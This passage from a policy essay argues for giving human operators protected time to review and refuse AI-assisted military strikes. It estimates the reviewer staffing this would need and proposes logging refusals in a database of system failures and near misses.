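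Those who want protected time argue that the right to refuse does little for an operator who has no chance to use it. The witnesses in Oliverio's report on Congress made a similar point about human approval. Supporters of human judgment can also accept that soldiers make mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment as a veteran of a Ranger platoon that fought for 27 hours in the Afghan mountains in 2009.

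The best reply to them is that delay can kill people too, and that extra time is wasted if the operator cannot check the target. This is a strong objection to a fixed delay for every weapon, but a much weaker one for planned strikes on buildings, where an army can add reviewers instead of slowing the campaign. Reviewing 1,000 targets for five minutes each would take about 83 hours of work, which eleven people could do in one eight-hour shift. Eleven people would noticeably enlarge the twenty-person targeting cell that the 18th Airborne Corps ran with Maven, but they are few compared with the 2,000 people such work once needed.

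The two sides have a real conflict over targets that are neither fixed nor about to attack, such as a suspected commander in a moving car. A minute's delay may lose such a target, and a mistake may kill a family. Commanders have to decide how many missed targets they would accept to prevent one wrongful strike, and they should do so before the operation, because an operator with ten seconds left can't make that decision.

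Giving operators time to refuse also does little good if refusing damages their careers. The Senate draft would create a database of system failures and near misses. The Pentagon could add refusals to it and investigate a random sample, rather than assume that operators who often refuse are obstructive or that those who never refuse are reliable.
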